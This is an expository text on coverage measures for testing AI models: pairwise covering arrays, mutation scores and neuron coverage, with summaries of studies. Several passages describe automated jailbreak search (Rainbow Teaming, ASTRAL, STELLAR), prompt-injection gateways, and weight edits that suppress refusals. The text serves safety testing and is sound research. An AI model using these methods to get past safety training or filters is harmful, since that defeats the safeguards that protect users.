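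The argument for counting pairs comes from experience with software faults. Kuhn and colleagues cite studies which found that most software failures are caused by one or two parameters, and progressively fewer are caused by three or more. If a program fails whenever two particular levels occur together, every pairwise covering array includes a test that triggers the failure. Language model failures may or may not follow the same pattern.

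### Nine prompts for 54 pairs

Take the request "Name the capital city of France" and vary it along four factors with three levels each:

- language: English, French or Spanish;
- encoding: plain text, Base64 or hexadecimal (which writes each character as a number in base 16);
- casing: ordinary, all lower case or all capitals;
- typos: none, one or two.

There are 3⁴ = 81 cells. There are also six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice gives nine pairs of levels, so the pairwise list has 6 × 9 = 54 entries. These nine prompts contain all 54:

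| Prompt | Language | Encoding | Casing | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | plain | ordinary | none |
| 2 | English | Base64 | lower | one |
| 3 | English | hexadecimal | capitals | two |
| 4 | French | plain | lower | two |
| 5 | French | Base64 | capitals | none |
| 6 | French | hexadecimal | ordinary | one |
| 7 | Spanish | plain | capitals | one |
| 8 | Spanish | Base64 | ordinary | two |
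| 9 | Spanish | hexadecimal | lower | none |

The tester translates the request, adds the typos, sets the casing and encodes the result last. Prompt 4 might read "nomme la capitalr de la framce", and prompt 7 "NOMBRA LA CAPITSL DE FRANCIA".

A reader can check the array by reading down any two columns. Casing and typos, for example, form nine different pairs in the nine rows. No smaller suite could cover every pair, because language and encoding alone form nine pairs and each prompt contains only one of them. Each prompt contains six pairs in total, so the nine prompts contain 54. There are also 54 pairs to cover, so each appears exactly once.

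The suite therefore has 100% pairwise coverage, but it contains only 36 of the 108 possible triples (33% three-way coverage) and 9 of the 81 cells (11%). Suppose a model fails only when a request is in French, in lower case and encoded in Base64. Prompts 2, 4 and 5 each have two of those three levels, but no prompt has all three, so the model passes the whole suite.

### The score depends on the list

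Suppose the tester now hears of another encoding, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Encoding then has four levels, which form 12 pairs with the levels of each of the other three factors, or 36 in all. Those three factors still form 27 pairs among themselves, which brings the total to 63. The same nine prompts cover 54 of these pairs, so coverage has dropped from 100% to 86%, although neither the model nor the suite has changed.

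Three more prompts would bring coverage back to 100%, but each further encoding would add another nine pairs. With 100 encodings, there would be 927 pairs, and the original suite would cover less than 6% of them. The percentage means little without the list used to calculate it, because the tester decides how long that list is.

Some levels also can't be combined. Morse code has no capital letters, so if the new encoding were Morse, pairing it with each of the three casing levels would give the same prompt. The tester would have to remove the impossible pairs from the denominator by hand.

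Paraphrase is harder to fit into a grid because it has no obvious levels. A tester could use "formal", "casual" and "childlike" as levels, but some wordings are both casual and childlike, many are none of the three, and two casual wordings may differ more from each other than from a formal one. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes "semantic-category coverage", which spans task types, linguistic styles and levels of complexity. A tester who adopts it still has to decide how many styles there are and which one each prompt belongs to.

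### Grids that researchers have used

The best-known grid for testing language software, CheckList, predates modern chatbots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a table whose rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation and the handling of names, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a comment about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a certain direction. For example, adding "You are lame." should not make a comment more positive. The last two types check metamorphic relations.

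To find out whether the table of capabilities helped, the researchers gave 18 people with experience in natural language processing two hours each to test a model that judged whether two questions were duplicates. Six worked unaided, six had short descriptions of the capabilities, and six had the descriptions and a tool for generating examples from templates. The results table gives averages per person. A test counts as a bug if the participant rated the severity of its failures at least 3 out of 5.

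| | Unaided | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the list also wrote more tests, so suite size complicates the comparison, as it does in studies of code coverage. But size does not seem to explain the whole difference. By the group averages, about 38% of the unaided group's tests found a bug, compared with 54% for the group that received only the list, though these figures are rough because each group had six people. A separate trial also suggests that CheckList helps find bugs. The Microsoft team responsible for a commercial model that labels text as positive or negative spent about five hours with it and found many bugs they had not known about, even though they already tested the product extensively.

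Safety researchers have used grids to search for failures as well as to organise tests. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles to make 100 cells, each holding one prompt. At each step, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a different cell, the model under test responds, and a judge model compares that response with the response to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more unsafe response stays in the cell. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

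The rule for placing prompts in their grid is weak. The program instructs the rewriting model to target a particular cell, then files the result there without checking that it fits, partly because a classifier used for the check could be wrong. The categories also overlap, so one effective prompt can fill many cells with small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues added a filter that rejects rewrites too similar to the prompt they came from. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, with a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1 rising from 0.42 to 0.79. The grid can therefore reach 100% coverage with close copies of a few prompts.

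In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) made coverage an explicit goal. They combined 14 safety categories, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques into a grid of 420 cells, and a language model wrote three prompts for each cell, or 1,260 in all. They compared this suite with 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, an existing collection, taking 90 at random from each safety category. They tested seven models with three versions of their generator. On five models, at least two versions found more than twice as many failures as the BeaverTails prompts. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best version found 22% and 31% more, respectively.

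This result is hard to attribute to the grid. The two suites were equally balanced across the safety categories, and the generator worked from 20 examples per category that had already drawn unsafe responses from GPT-3.5, while the comparison prompts were a random sample. The experiment shows that the whole system finds failures well, but it doesn't separate the effect of covering cells from the effect of a better prompt generator. Persuasion technique may even have been an unnecessary factor. It multiplies the number of cells by five but made no striking difference to the number of failures, whereas writing style made a large difference.

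Outside researchers have nevertheless applied ASTRAL's criterion to a commercial model before its release, as *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes.

### When the grid grows too large

Ugarte and colleagues expected their grid to grow, since a tester might want to add languages, and suggested pairwise testing to limit the number of prompts. Their three factors form 184 pairs of values, and 84 well-chosen prompts would cover them all, whereas one prompt per cell requires 420.

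Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, do not try to cover the whole grid. They point out that eight factors with five levels each produce over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds per test. The size of the grid depends on the application. For example, the grid for their safety study had 5,600 combinations, which would take about eight hours at that speed, while the grid for an in-car navigation assistant had 11,664,000, which would take nearly two years.

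STELLAR runs an evolutionary search over the grid. It tries random combinations, has a language model write a prompt for each, scores the responses, and then mixes and alters the combinations that led to the worst responses. In the safety study, Sorokin and colleagues compared it with ASTRAL, with random combinations and with a suite based on four-way coverage. They gave each method two hours per model on six models and averaged the results over six runs. On average, STELLAR's tests had a failure rate 2.2 times that of the best alternative.

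The comparison among the other three methods is a better test of coverage. ASTRAL found more failures than random and four-way testing on only two of the six models, and on the other four the three methods performed about equally. The researchers conclude that coverage guidance brought "limited benefit" in this study. A useful coverage criterion should at least beat random testing, and neither coverage method did so consistently. The comparison with ASTRAL is not perfectly even, because ASTRAL kept its original factors while random testing and STELLAR used a larger set.

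A count of failures also doesn't show how varied they are. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all four methods into clusters and measured what share of the clusters each method reached. On four of the six models, random and four-way testing reached more clusters than STELLAR, despite finding fewer failures. On DeepSeek-V3, for example, they reached 89% and 88%, against 79% for STELLAR. On GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to make fail, STELLAR reached 98%, against 96% for both random and four-way testing. A follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), keeps the same kinds of factor but steers the search towards variety.

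Research on attacks shows the same tension between breadth and success. *Technique coverage* is the share of categories in a published list of attack techniques for which at least one attempt succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, found that the search with the widest coverage (31 of 34 categories) succeeded in 42.9% of test scenarios, while another that had been trained in advance covered only 21 categories but succeeded in 84.1% with the same amount of computing. A developer would learn more about how often a system breaks from the second search, but more about how many ways it breaks from the first.

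### What a passing suite leaves out

We can rarely tell what a reduced test suite missed, because nobody runs the omitted tests. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran every test on a grid small enough to finish. They studied models that answer questions about pictures, so only half of their perturbations concern text, but the design applies to any grid.

The study used 1,500 pairs of a picture and a question. It applied five kinds of change to the pictures, such as blurring, and five to the questions: typos, slips to a neighbouring key, confusions between similar characters, irregular spacing and punctuation, and odd casing. Each kind of change came in four strengths, so each pair had one unaltered version, 40 versions with a single change, and 20 × 20 = 400 versions with both picture and question altered. Four models gave 2,646,000 responses in all. Two people read 300 of the altered questions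 and judged that every one kept its meaning, so changes in meaning are unlikely to explain much of the results that follow.

Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both unaltered and under all 40 single changes. It got 155 of these (28.7%) wrong under at least one of the 400 combinations, even though only about 0.5% of its individual responses to combinations were wrong. A low average error rate can hide many questions that each fail under a few combinations.

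Next, consider a tester who also runs the 25 combinations at maximum strength, on the theory that a model which survives the worst conditions will survive milder ones. After those tests, 448 questions have a clean record. Wan and Wang define *residual failure* as the share of such accepted questions that fail elsewhere in the grid:

63 / 448 = 14.1%.

The figure for Qwen3-VL was 11.4%. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL passed all 40 single changes and all 25 of the strongest combinations, but a slight blur combined with mild character confusions changed its answer from "Black" to "Brown". When Wan and Wang repeated the tests, about 90% of the failed tests failed again, while fewer than 1% of the matched passing tests failed. Random variation therefore explains little of the gap.

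They also tested covering arrays directly. They described each combination by four factors (the kind and strength of the picture change, and the kind and strength of the text change) and built 64 different pairwise arrays of 25 combinations each. The table shows what share of the vulnerable questions each method found with 25 tests per question.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
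|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Here coverage does beat chance, by 9 to 13 percentage points, but it does worse than trying the strongest changes first and much worse than using records of where other models failed. This fits the criticism in *TestifAI* (2026) that earlier work applying combinatorial testing to neural networks aimed at diversity and coverage without modelling how combined perturbations affect behaviour. Learning an order from other models' failures requires first running the full grid on those models. The four models were fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for larger ones.

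Two more details count against treating pairwise coverage as a measure of quality. First, all 64 arrays had 100% coverage, but the share of Qwen2.5-VL's vulnerable questions they found ranged from 41% to 61%. Second, the 100% figure depends on describing each combination by four factors. If a tester treats the picture version and the text version as two factors with 20 levels each, pairwise coverage requires all 400 combinations, and the same array of 25 combinations covers 6%.

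### Empty cells and full ones

Even with these weaknesses, grids are useful because they show which combinations are untested, which a thousand prompts chosen without a grid would not. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with four on/off settings, which form 24 pairs of values. A test suite covers 19 of them, or 79%. The percentage alone is not much use, but the calculation also identifies the five missing pairs, so the tester can quickly write tests for them.

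Outside reviewers can also inspect a grid. They can object that it omits a language, check whether the prompts in a cell belong there, or run the same cells on a competitor's model. The CheckList experiment shows how much testers overlook without a grid. Ribeiro and colleagues found that unaided participants tested only vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to things like typos, and occasionally who did what to whom. The groups with the list tested every capability on it, including negation and the order of events. The list was incomplete, as its designers acknowledged, and the Microsoft team soon proposed additions. But a missing category is easier to add to a published table than to notice in an unstructured collection of prompts.

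None of this requires the uniformity assumption. An empty cell means that nobody has tried that kind of input, whether or not such inputs behave alike. But tests in a filled cell support a conclusion about untested prompts only if the assumption holds, and the evidence is strongly against it.

The result of a single test in CheckList's negation row depends heavily on the kind of sentence chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues tried several kinds of negated sentence on models that label text as positive, negative or neutral. RoBERTa, a research model, failed on 2.6% of sentences that negate something bad ("The food is not poor") and on 95.4% of those that negate something neutral ("This aircraft is not private"). Microsoft's commercial model failed on 18.8% of the first kind and on every sentence with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". In the user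 study, participants without templates often missed bugs because they tested the right capability with too few kinds of example.

A tester can split negation into several rows, but the same problem can return inside each one. Large numbers of tests don't solve it either. Ugarte and colleagues found that only one of the 839 entries about drugs in a safety collection mentioned fentanyl, the leading cause of drug-related deaths. Claim coverage had a similar problem, since models that refused one prompt in a cell often complied with a variant of it.

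Rainbow Teaming provides the clearest evidence that two test suites can cover the same categories yet give opposite impressions of a model's safety. Samvelyan and colleagues filled a 100-cell grid of risks and styles with prompts separately for several models, then tried each set of prompts on the other models. Prompts found by attacking Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded against that model 95% of the time, while prompts found by attacking Mistral 7B succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B 1% of the time.

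They then tried to repair the model. They filled the grid 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the grids, and kept the 300 prompts from the other three for testing. Before training, 92% of the test prompts succeeded, and afterwards only about one prompt (0.3%) did. The test suite had three prompts for every cell, so its coverage was complete by any count of cells.

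A new search of the retrained model, using the same grid, found successful prompts in about 39% of the cells. Dozens of these cells had looked safe when tested with three prompts each, but other prompts in them broke the model. The new search was a harder test because it adapted to the retrained model, while the 300 held-out prompts came from attacks on the old one. A tester who picked fresh prompts at random would probably have found fewer failures. But real attackers also adapt, so the 39% is closer to the figure a developer needs.

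*RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that qualifies for a cell instead of only the best one, which shows more of each cell's failures. But it gives no rule for how many prompts in a cell must pass before a tester can presume the untested ones are safe.

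## Mutation score: testing the tests with deliberate faults

Filling every cell of a grid doesn't show that the tests in it would detect a fault. Testers of ordinary code check this directly with *mutation testing*. They make many copies of a program, put one small fault in each, and run the test suite on every copy. Each faulty copy is a *mutant*. A test *kills* a mutant if the mutant's output on that test differs from the original's.

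One mutant of the ticket program changes `age < 12` on line 3 to `age <= 12`. Ages 8 and 30 produce the same prices in both versions, so a suite of those two tests leaves the mutant alive, even though it covers every branch. Only age 12 kills it, and a tester who adds that test and looks up the right price will discover that the original program is wrong. Another mutant changes the line to `age <= 11`. If ages are whole numbers, this mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. Testers call it an *equivalent mutant* and leave it out of the calculation. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the usual definition:

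mutation score = killed mutants / non-equivalent mutants.

Suppose a tool generates 20 mutants, of which 2 are equivalent, and a suite kills 12. The score is 12/18, or 67%, and each of the six survivors points to a missing test. A tester who misses the two equivalent mutants will report 12/20, or 60%. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) leaves them in the denominator on the grounds that they are rare.

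Mutation scores can distinguish between test suites with similar code coverage. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) examined tests that language models had written for 100 Python classes. Code coverage was at or near its maximum for every combination of model and prompt, but mutation scores varied with the model. Redundant tests don't raise the mutation score. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 20 tests per programming problem, and roughly the first five accounted for more than 85% of the full suite's score.

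### Altering the program or altering the prompt

Researchers also use the word "mutation" for altering a prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Moshood and colleagues do with their seven operators. This tests the model but doesn't yield a mutation score, because nobody has planted a fault for the prompts to detect.

However, some text is part of the system under test, and altering that text does create a mutant. *MILE* (2024) alters the worked examples a developer includes in a prompt, leaves the model unchanged, and uses the results to score a set of test questions. The *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, is also part of the system, while the user's message is the test.

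### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults are useful only if tests that catch them also catch real ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, trace the argument for this to two hypotheses from the 1970s. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble the mistakes they make. The *coupling effect* is the claim that tests that catch all simple faults will also catch more complex ones.

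The best-known evidence comes from *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014). According to Ahmed and colleagues, Just and colleagues found that mutation score correlated significantly with the detection of real faults in several Java projects. They controlled for code coverage, so the correlation was not simply due to some suites running more of the code. Later studies found similar links at Google and on a larger collection of Java faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes, who also worked on the 2014 study, relied on this link in their own code coverage experiment, which used only planted faults.

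However, *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites work by Patterson and colleagues, who studied methods for choosing which tests to run first and concluded that mutants may be poor substitutes for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may contain too many simple arithmetic and logical errors and too few faulty algorithms.

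Even for programs, a mutation score also depends heavily on how the mutants are made, so it means little without a description of them. Wang and colleagues compared three generators on 1,991 real Java bugs, checking whether the tests that reveal each bug also detect the mutants generated for it. The detection rate was 93% for their own generator, which had learned from real bugs, and 58% and 32% for the other two.

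### Mutants of neural networks

Researchers brought the method to neural networks in 2018. DeepMutation, by Ma and colleagues, introduced two ways of making mutants. One is to damage the training data or the training program, for example by mislabelling examples or removing a layer, and then train a new network. The other is to damage a trained network, for example by adding noise to its *weights*, the numbers set during training. MuNN, by Shen and colleagues, independently took the second approach in the same year. DeepCrime, by Humbatova and colleagues (2021), took the first. It identified 35 kinds of fault from developers' reports and interviews, and implemented 24 of them.

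A network trained twice on the same data usually ends up with different weights and makes somewhat different mistakes. If testers counted every difference in output as a kill, they would also "kill" copies with no injected fault. DeepCrime therefore trains several copies of the original and of each mutant. For one test input, the *killing probability* is the share of original-mutant pairs in which only the original answers correctly. If this happens in three of five pairs, the killing probability is 0.6.

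Ahmed and colleagues used these probabilities to test the coupling effect on 86 real faults in small networks that classify data. For a mutant M, a real fault F and test inputs t, they defined *coupling strength* as

Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ KP_M(t),

where KP is the killing probability. Suppose one input detects the mutant with probability 0.6 and the real fault with probability 0.8, and a second detects the mutant with probability 0.4 but never detects the fault. The coupling strength is then (0.6 + 0) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6.

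That is about the typical value for the best retrained mutants, while the best mutants made by editing finished networks reached about 0.5. Retrained mutants were significantly more realistic overall, but they take much longer to make. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study in which editing finished networks was about 150 times faster. Coupling therefore exists in neural networks, but it is only partial.

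### What would count as a mutant of a safety-trained model

A tester could weaken a language model's safety in three main ways. In each case, the mutant would count as killed if the suite drew significantly more unsafe responses from it than from the original.

Perturbing the weights takes the least compute of any way to alter the model itself, because it needs no training. The tester does need access to the weights, and must still run the whole suite on every mutant. A large change can make a mutant too easy to kill. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals, and the edited model complied with all 20 harmful prompts. Almost any suite of forbidden requests would kill that mutant, so killing it is little evidence that the suite is good. DeepCrime discards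 such trivial mutants. A tiny change may leave every refusal intact, which makes the mutant equivalent to the original, but a tester can't establish this without trying every prompt.

Leaving out part of the safety training is more realistic, because a developer could make that mistake. Each omission requires training at least one new model, and ideally several, so that the effect of the omission can be separated from chance. A few such models have already been released. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) studied how well refusals survive later editing, using seven released versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differ in their safety-related training data. It did not use them to grade test suites. A mutant of this kind is equivalent if the remaining training teaches the same refusals.

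The third option is to remove a rule from the system prompt or from a filter that screens inputs. This takes almost no effort, and the competent programmer hypothesis fits it well, since people write these rules and sometimes delete one by accident. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, so a random change to them doesn't correspond to a mistake anyone would make.

Rules and filters usually work in layers, which makes equivalent mutants common. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway that screens text for prompt injections, instructions planted in material that a model reads. The gateway sent 7,453 of 25,000 test prompts to a classifier, but it was built to block nearly all of them whatever the classifier decided. Forcing the classifier to call everything harmless changed only 140 decisions, all for the worse, and forcing it to call everything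 an attack changed 12, all for the better. The test prompts killed both mutants by the usual statistical standard, including the one that improved the gateway.

Even "removing the filter" was ambiguous. Switching off the classifier changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on what happened to the inputs it would have judged.

*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem in self-driving software by distinguishing two kinds of kill. In a *weak kill*, the mutant changes the car's control signals, such as steering, without affecting safety, while in a *strong kill* it causes a safety violation that the original avoided. For a chatbot, a weak kill might be a changed filter decision and a strong kill a harmful answer that reaches the user.

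### How the kill rule changes the score

Because a language model's answers vary, testers need a rule for when a difference counts as a kill. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, run each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A test kills the mutant if at least two of the mutant's three runs differ from the original's majority result, and a suite kills the mutant if at least one of its tests does.

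This rule can produce false kills. Suppose a chatbot refuses each of 100 requests 90% of the time, and the tester has recorded "refuses" as the original's result for all of them. An unaltered copy will comply in at least two of three runs on any one request with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The chance that this happens on at least one of the 100 requests is 1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰, or about 94%, so the suite would very likely "kill" a faultless copy. Kahani and Bagherzadeh reduce the risk by running each mutant only on tests related to the change, and acknowledge that individual kills can be unreliable.

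A tester can avoid most false kills by comparing pass rates across the whole suite, but this can miss faults that affect only a few scenarios. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), a suite detects a fault in an airline's AI agent only if the pass rate falls by more than 10 percentage points and the drop is statistically reliable. One of the faults deletes the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule. If only 8 of 100 test scenarios involve that rule, the suite would miss the deletion even if all eight went from passing to failing, because the pass rate would fall by only 8 points.

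Rules for excluding equivalent mutants create a similar difficulty. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, treats a mutant as equivalent if a set number of trials shows no significant difference. This rule would also remove mutants that are merely hard to detect from the denominator, which raises the score. People can inspect the mutants of small rule-based chatbots by hand, but they can't inspect a large model's weights this way. In *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (2025), researchers checked the mutants of seven chatbots and discarded eight mutants as equivalent.

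### Prompt suites that researchers have scored

Several teams have used mutants to grade prompts. In *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots*, Clerissi, Masserini and Micucci (2025) planted faults in chatbots for tasks such as booking flights and exposed weaknesses in automatically generated test conversations. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's study, the most detailed on current language models, covers ten systems in which several AI agents share the work and each agent may use only certain software tools. In one system, an agent answers airline customers' questions but must not change their seats.

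The researchers altered these arrangements to make 1,084 mutants and tested them in 29,601 agent runs. They scored four suites under two of their kill criteria. The first counts any change in which tools the agents use and how they hand over work as a kill, while the second counts only the successful use of a forbidden tool.

| Suite | Any change in coordination | Forbidden tool used |
|---|---|---|
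| Basic checks near the system's entry point | 72% | 56% |
| Random tenth of all tests | 49% | 40% |
| Task-success tests | 56% | 50% |
| One test for every agent, tool permission, restriction and handover | 100% | 100% |

The full suite scores 100% by construction, because the researchers counted a mutant as killable only if a test from that suite killed it. On the safety criterion, this rule excluded 10 of the 126 mutants that gave an agent a forbidden permission, because no test led the agent to use it. Including those ten would lower the full suite's safety score to about 95%.

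The other three rows are more informative. About half the safety faults went unnoticed because ordinary tests ask agents to do their jobs and rarely give them a reason to break a rule. Wiping an agent's instructions was also hard to detect. Under a third criterion, which considers whether the agent completed its task and what steps it took, the three smaller suites caught only 27% to 38% of the killable mutants with wiped instructions. However, the suites differed several-fold in size, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh did not compare equal numbers of prompts.

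A low score can also reflect a weakness in the system rather than the tests. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built a second gateway from public classifiers and made 400 mutants by randomising or shuffling one classifier's decisions. Their main collection of 25,000 prompts killed all 400. A separate set of 2,003 prompts killed only 14, or 3.5%, no more than the statistical test would allow by chance. The second set was smaller, but the classifier was also barely better than guessing on those prompts, so replacing its decisions with random ones barely made them worse.

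These studies score test suites for agents, chatbots and filters. No published study appears to have used mutants of a language model's weights or safety training to score a suite of jailbreak prompts.

### Whether the coupling effect extends to jailbreaks

A mutation score is informative about jailbreaks only if suites that detect planted weaknesses also detect natural ones. There is some reason to expect this. A suite with no forbidden requests will kill few safety mutants and find few jailbreaks, so a very low score is a sound warning. Subtle mutants could be a more demanding test. If a mutant is only slightly more likely to comply than the original, the prompts that kill it are probably ones that the original only just refuses, and jailbreaks plausibly lie close to such prompts. *AgentAssay* gives a theorem that puts a lower limit on the probability that a suite with a given mutation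 score will detect a real regression, meaning a change that makes an agent worse. But the theorem assumes the coupling effect, so it isn't evidence that the effect holds.

A test suite can have a high mutation score and still miss jailbreaks, because the score measures sensitivity to *changes* in the model, while a jailbreak exploits a weakness in the original. For example, deleting the museum chatbot's rule against giving out staff phone numbers from its system prompt creates a mutant. The request "Give me the curator's phone number" kills this mutant, because the original refuses and the mutant complies. With one such mutant for every rule, a suite with one plain request per rule could score 100%. Yet the original chatbot might reveal the number to anyone who asks in French, and the suite would not detect this.

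If the tester adds the French request, both the original model and the mutant comply, so the prompt doesn't kill the mutant or raise the score. A suite of only successful jailbreaks could score zero on mutants that only weaken the model, even though no developer would call it a bad suite. Its prompts can raise the score only after the developer fixes the original model to refuse them.

Choosing the mutants is another obstacle. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), which examines errors in checks of AI benchmarks, observes that planting faults "presupposes you already know which faults to inject". A developer can remove the training examples that deal with a known kind of attack and see whether the test results change, but can't do this for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, because there are no such examples to remove.

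The objections are much stronger than the case for coupling when the mutants are crude, such as those made by deleting rules or heavily editing weights. They are weaker against using mutation scores to choose a suite for checking updates, because there the developer wants to know whether a change has weakened the model. The method of Ahmed and colleagues, who made mutants from repaired networks and compared them with the faulty versions, suggests how to test whether subtle mutants do better. Samvelyan and colleagues produced a similar pair of repaired and unrepaired models when they trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts that Rainbow Teaming had found. A researcher could make mutants of the repaired model and measure whether the prompts that kill them also succeed against the unrepaired one.

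## Neuron coverage: counting activated units

Neuron coverage adapts line coverage to neural networks by counting activated units instead of executed lines of code. It requires only the model and access to the values it computes internally, whereas a mutation score requires a set of faulty models, which take a lot of resources to make.

A *unit*, or neuron, is a small calculation inside a network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common function keeps the total if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. The unit's output for a given input is its *activation*. Units form layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next.

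Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). For a test suite T, a set of units N and a threshold t, it is

|{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the activation of unit n on input x. In words, it is the share of units that at least one test pushes above the threshold.

Neuron coverage easily meets two of the four requirements for a coverage figure. The list of units is finite, and software can determine exactly which units a prompt activates, so nobody has to judge what the prompt means. It has difficulty meeting the other two, uniformity and the link with faults.

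### Full coverage with three prompts

Consider a model with a single layer of four units. The table gives invented activations for three prompts.

| Prompt | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital city of France | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Translate "good morning" into Spanish | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| What is 12 times 7? | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0, the first prompt covers units 1 and 2, for a score of 50%. The second adds unit 3 and the third adds unit 4, so the suite reaches 100%.

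Four units can be on or off in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the suite has produced only three. Units 3 and 4 have never been active together. Suppose a prompt asking for a Spanish translation of "What is 12 times 7?" activates both, and the model replies "84" instead of translating. The suite misses this failure, and adding the prompt would not raise the score.

The score also depends on the threshold. At 0.65 the same three prompts cover 75% of the units, and at 0.75 they cover 50%.

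Pei and colleagues use a similar case to argue for more thorough testing. They imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars but mistakes a clown for a car when the units for "nose" and "red" are both active. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would activate those units separately, so a test suite could reach full neuron coverage without including a clown.

### Variants of the measure

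Several later criteria are designed to capture combinations of units or differences in how strongly they respond. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) proposed two that rank the units within each layer. *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of units that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. In the example, units 1, 3 and 4 each rank first on at least one test, so top-1 coverage is 75%.

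*Top-k patterns* counts the different combinations of top-k units across all layers. Each of the three example prompts produces a different top-1 pattern, so the count is three. The number of possible patterns grows rapidly with the number of layers. A network with 32 layers of 1,000 units has 1,000³² = 10⁹⁶ possible top-1 patterns, which is nearly as unmanageable as the number of twenty-token strings.

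*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) treats a layer's activations as a point in space. An input adds coverage only if its point lies farther than a chosen distance from every point already recorded. Odena and Goodfellow rejected counting every new point because almost any input would then add coverage. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the resulting score as the number of clusters. The score depends heavily on the chosen distance. The example prompts form three clusters at a distance of 1, two at 1.2 and one at 1.3.

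*Layer-wise neural coverage* uses no threshold. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, measure how widely activations vary and how far units rise and fall together. For a layer of m units, the score is

(1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of units i and j over the test suite, and cov(i, i) is the variance of unit i. The layer scores are then added together.

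### The early case for neuron coverage

DeepXplore tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malicious software. It used disagreement as its oracle, because if networks trained for the same task gave different outputs, at least one was probably wrong. It searched for changes to each starting input that would make the networks disagree and activate units that no earlier test had activated. It found thousands of disagreements. In one, darkening a picture of a road made a steering network turn right, towards a guardrail, instead of left.

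Pei and colleagues gave three kinds of evidence for their measure. First, ten random inputs ran 100% of the code in every network but activated at most 34% of the units, so neuron coverage could at least be used to detect differences that code coverage missed. Second, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active units on average, while images of different digits shared about 46. Third, they ran the search on digits with and without the goal of raising coverage, in three separate comparisons. Adding the goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point each time and made the generated images differ from their starting images by 7% to 30% more.

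The third comparison is weaker than it looks. The search with the coverage goal found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues reasonably argue that the variety of disagreements matters more than their number, since many can share one cause. But they measured variety by how much each image had changed from the original, and a heavily altered image can expose the same fault as a lightly altered one.

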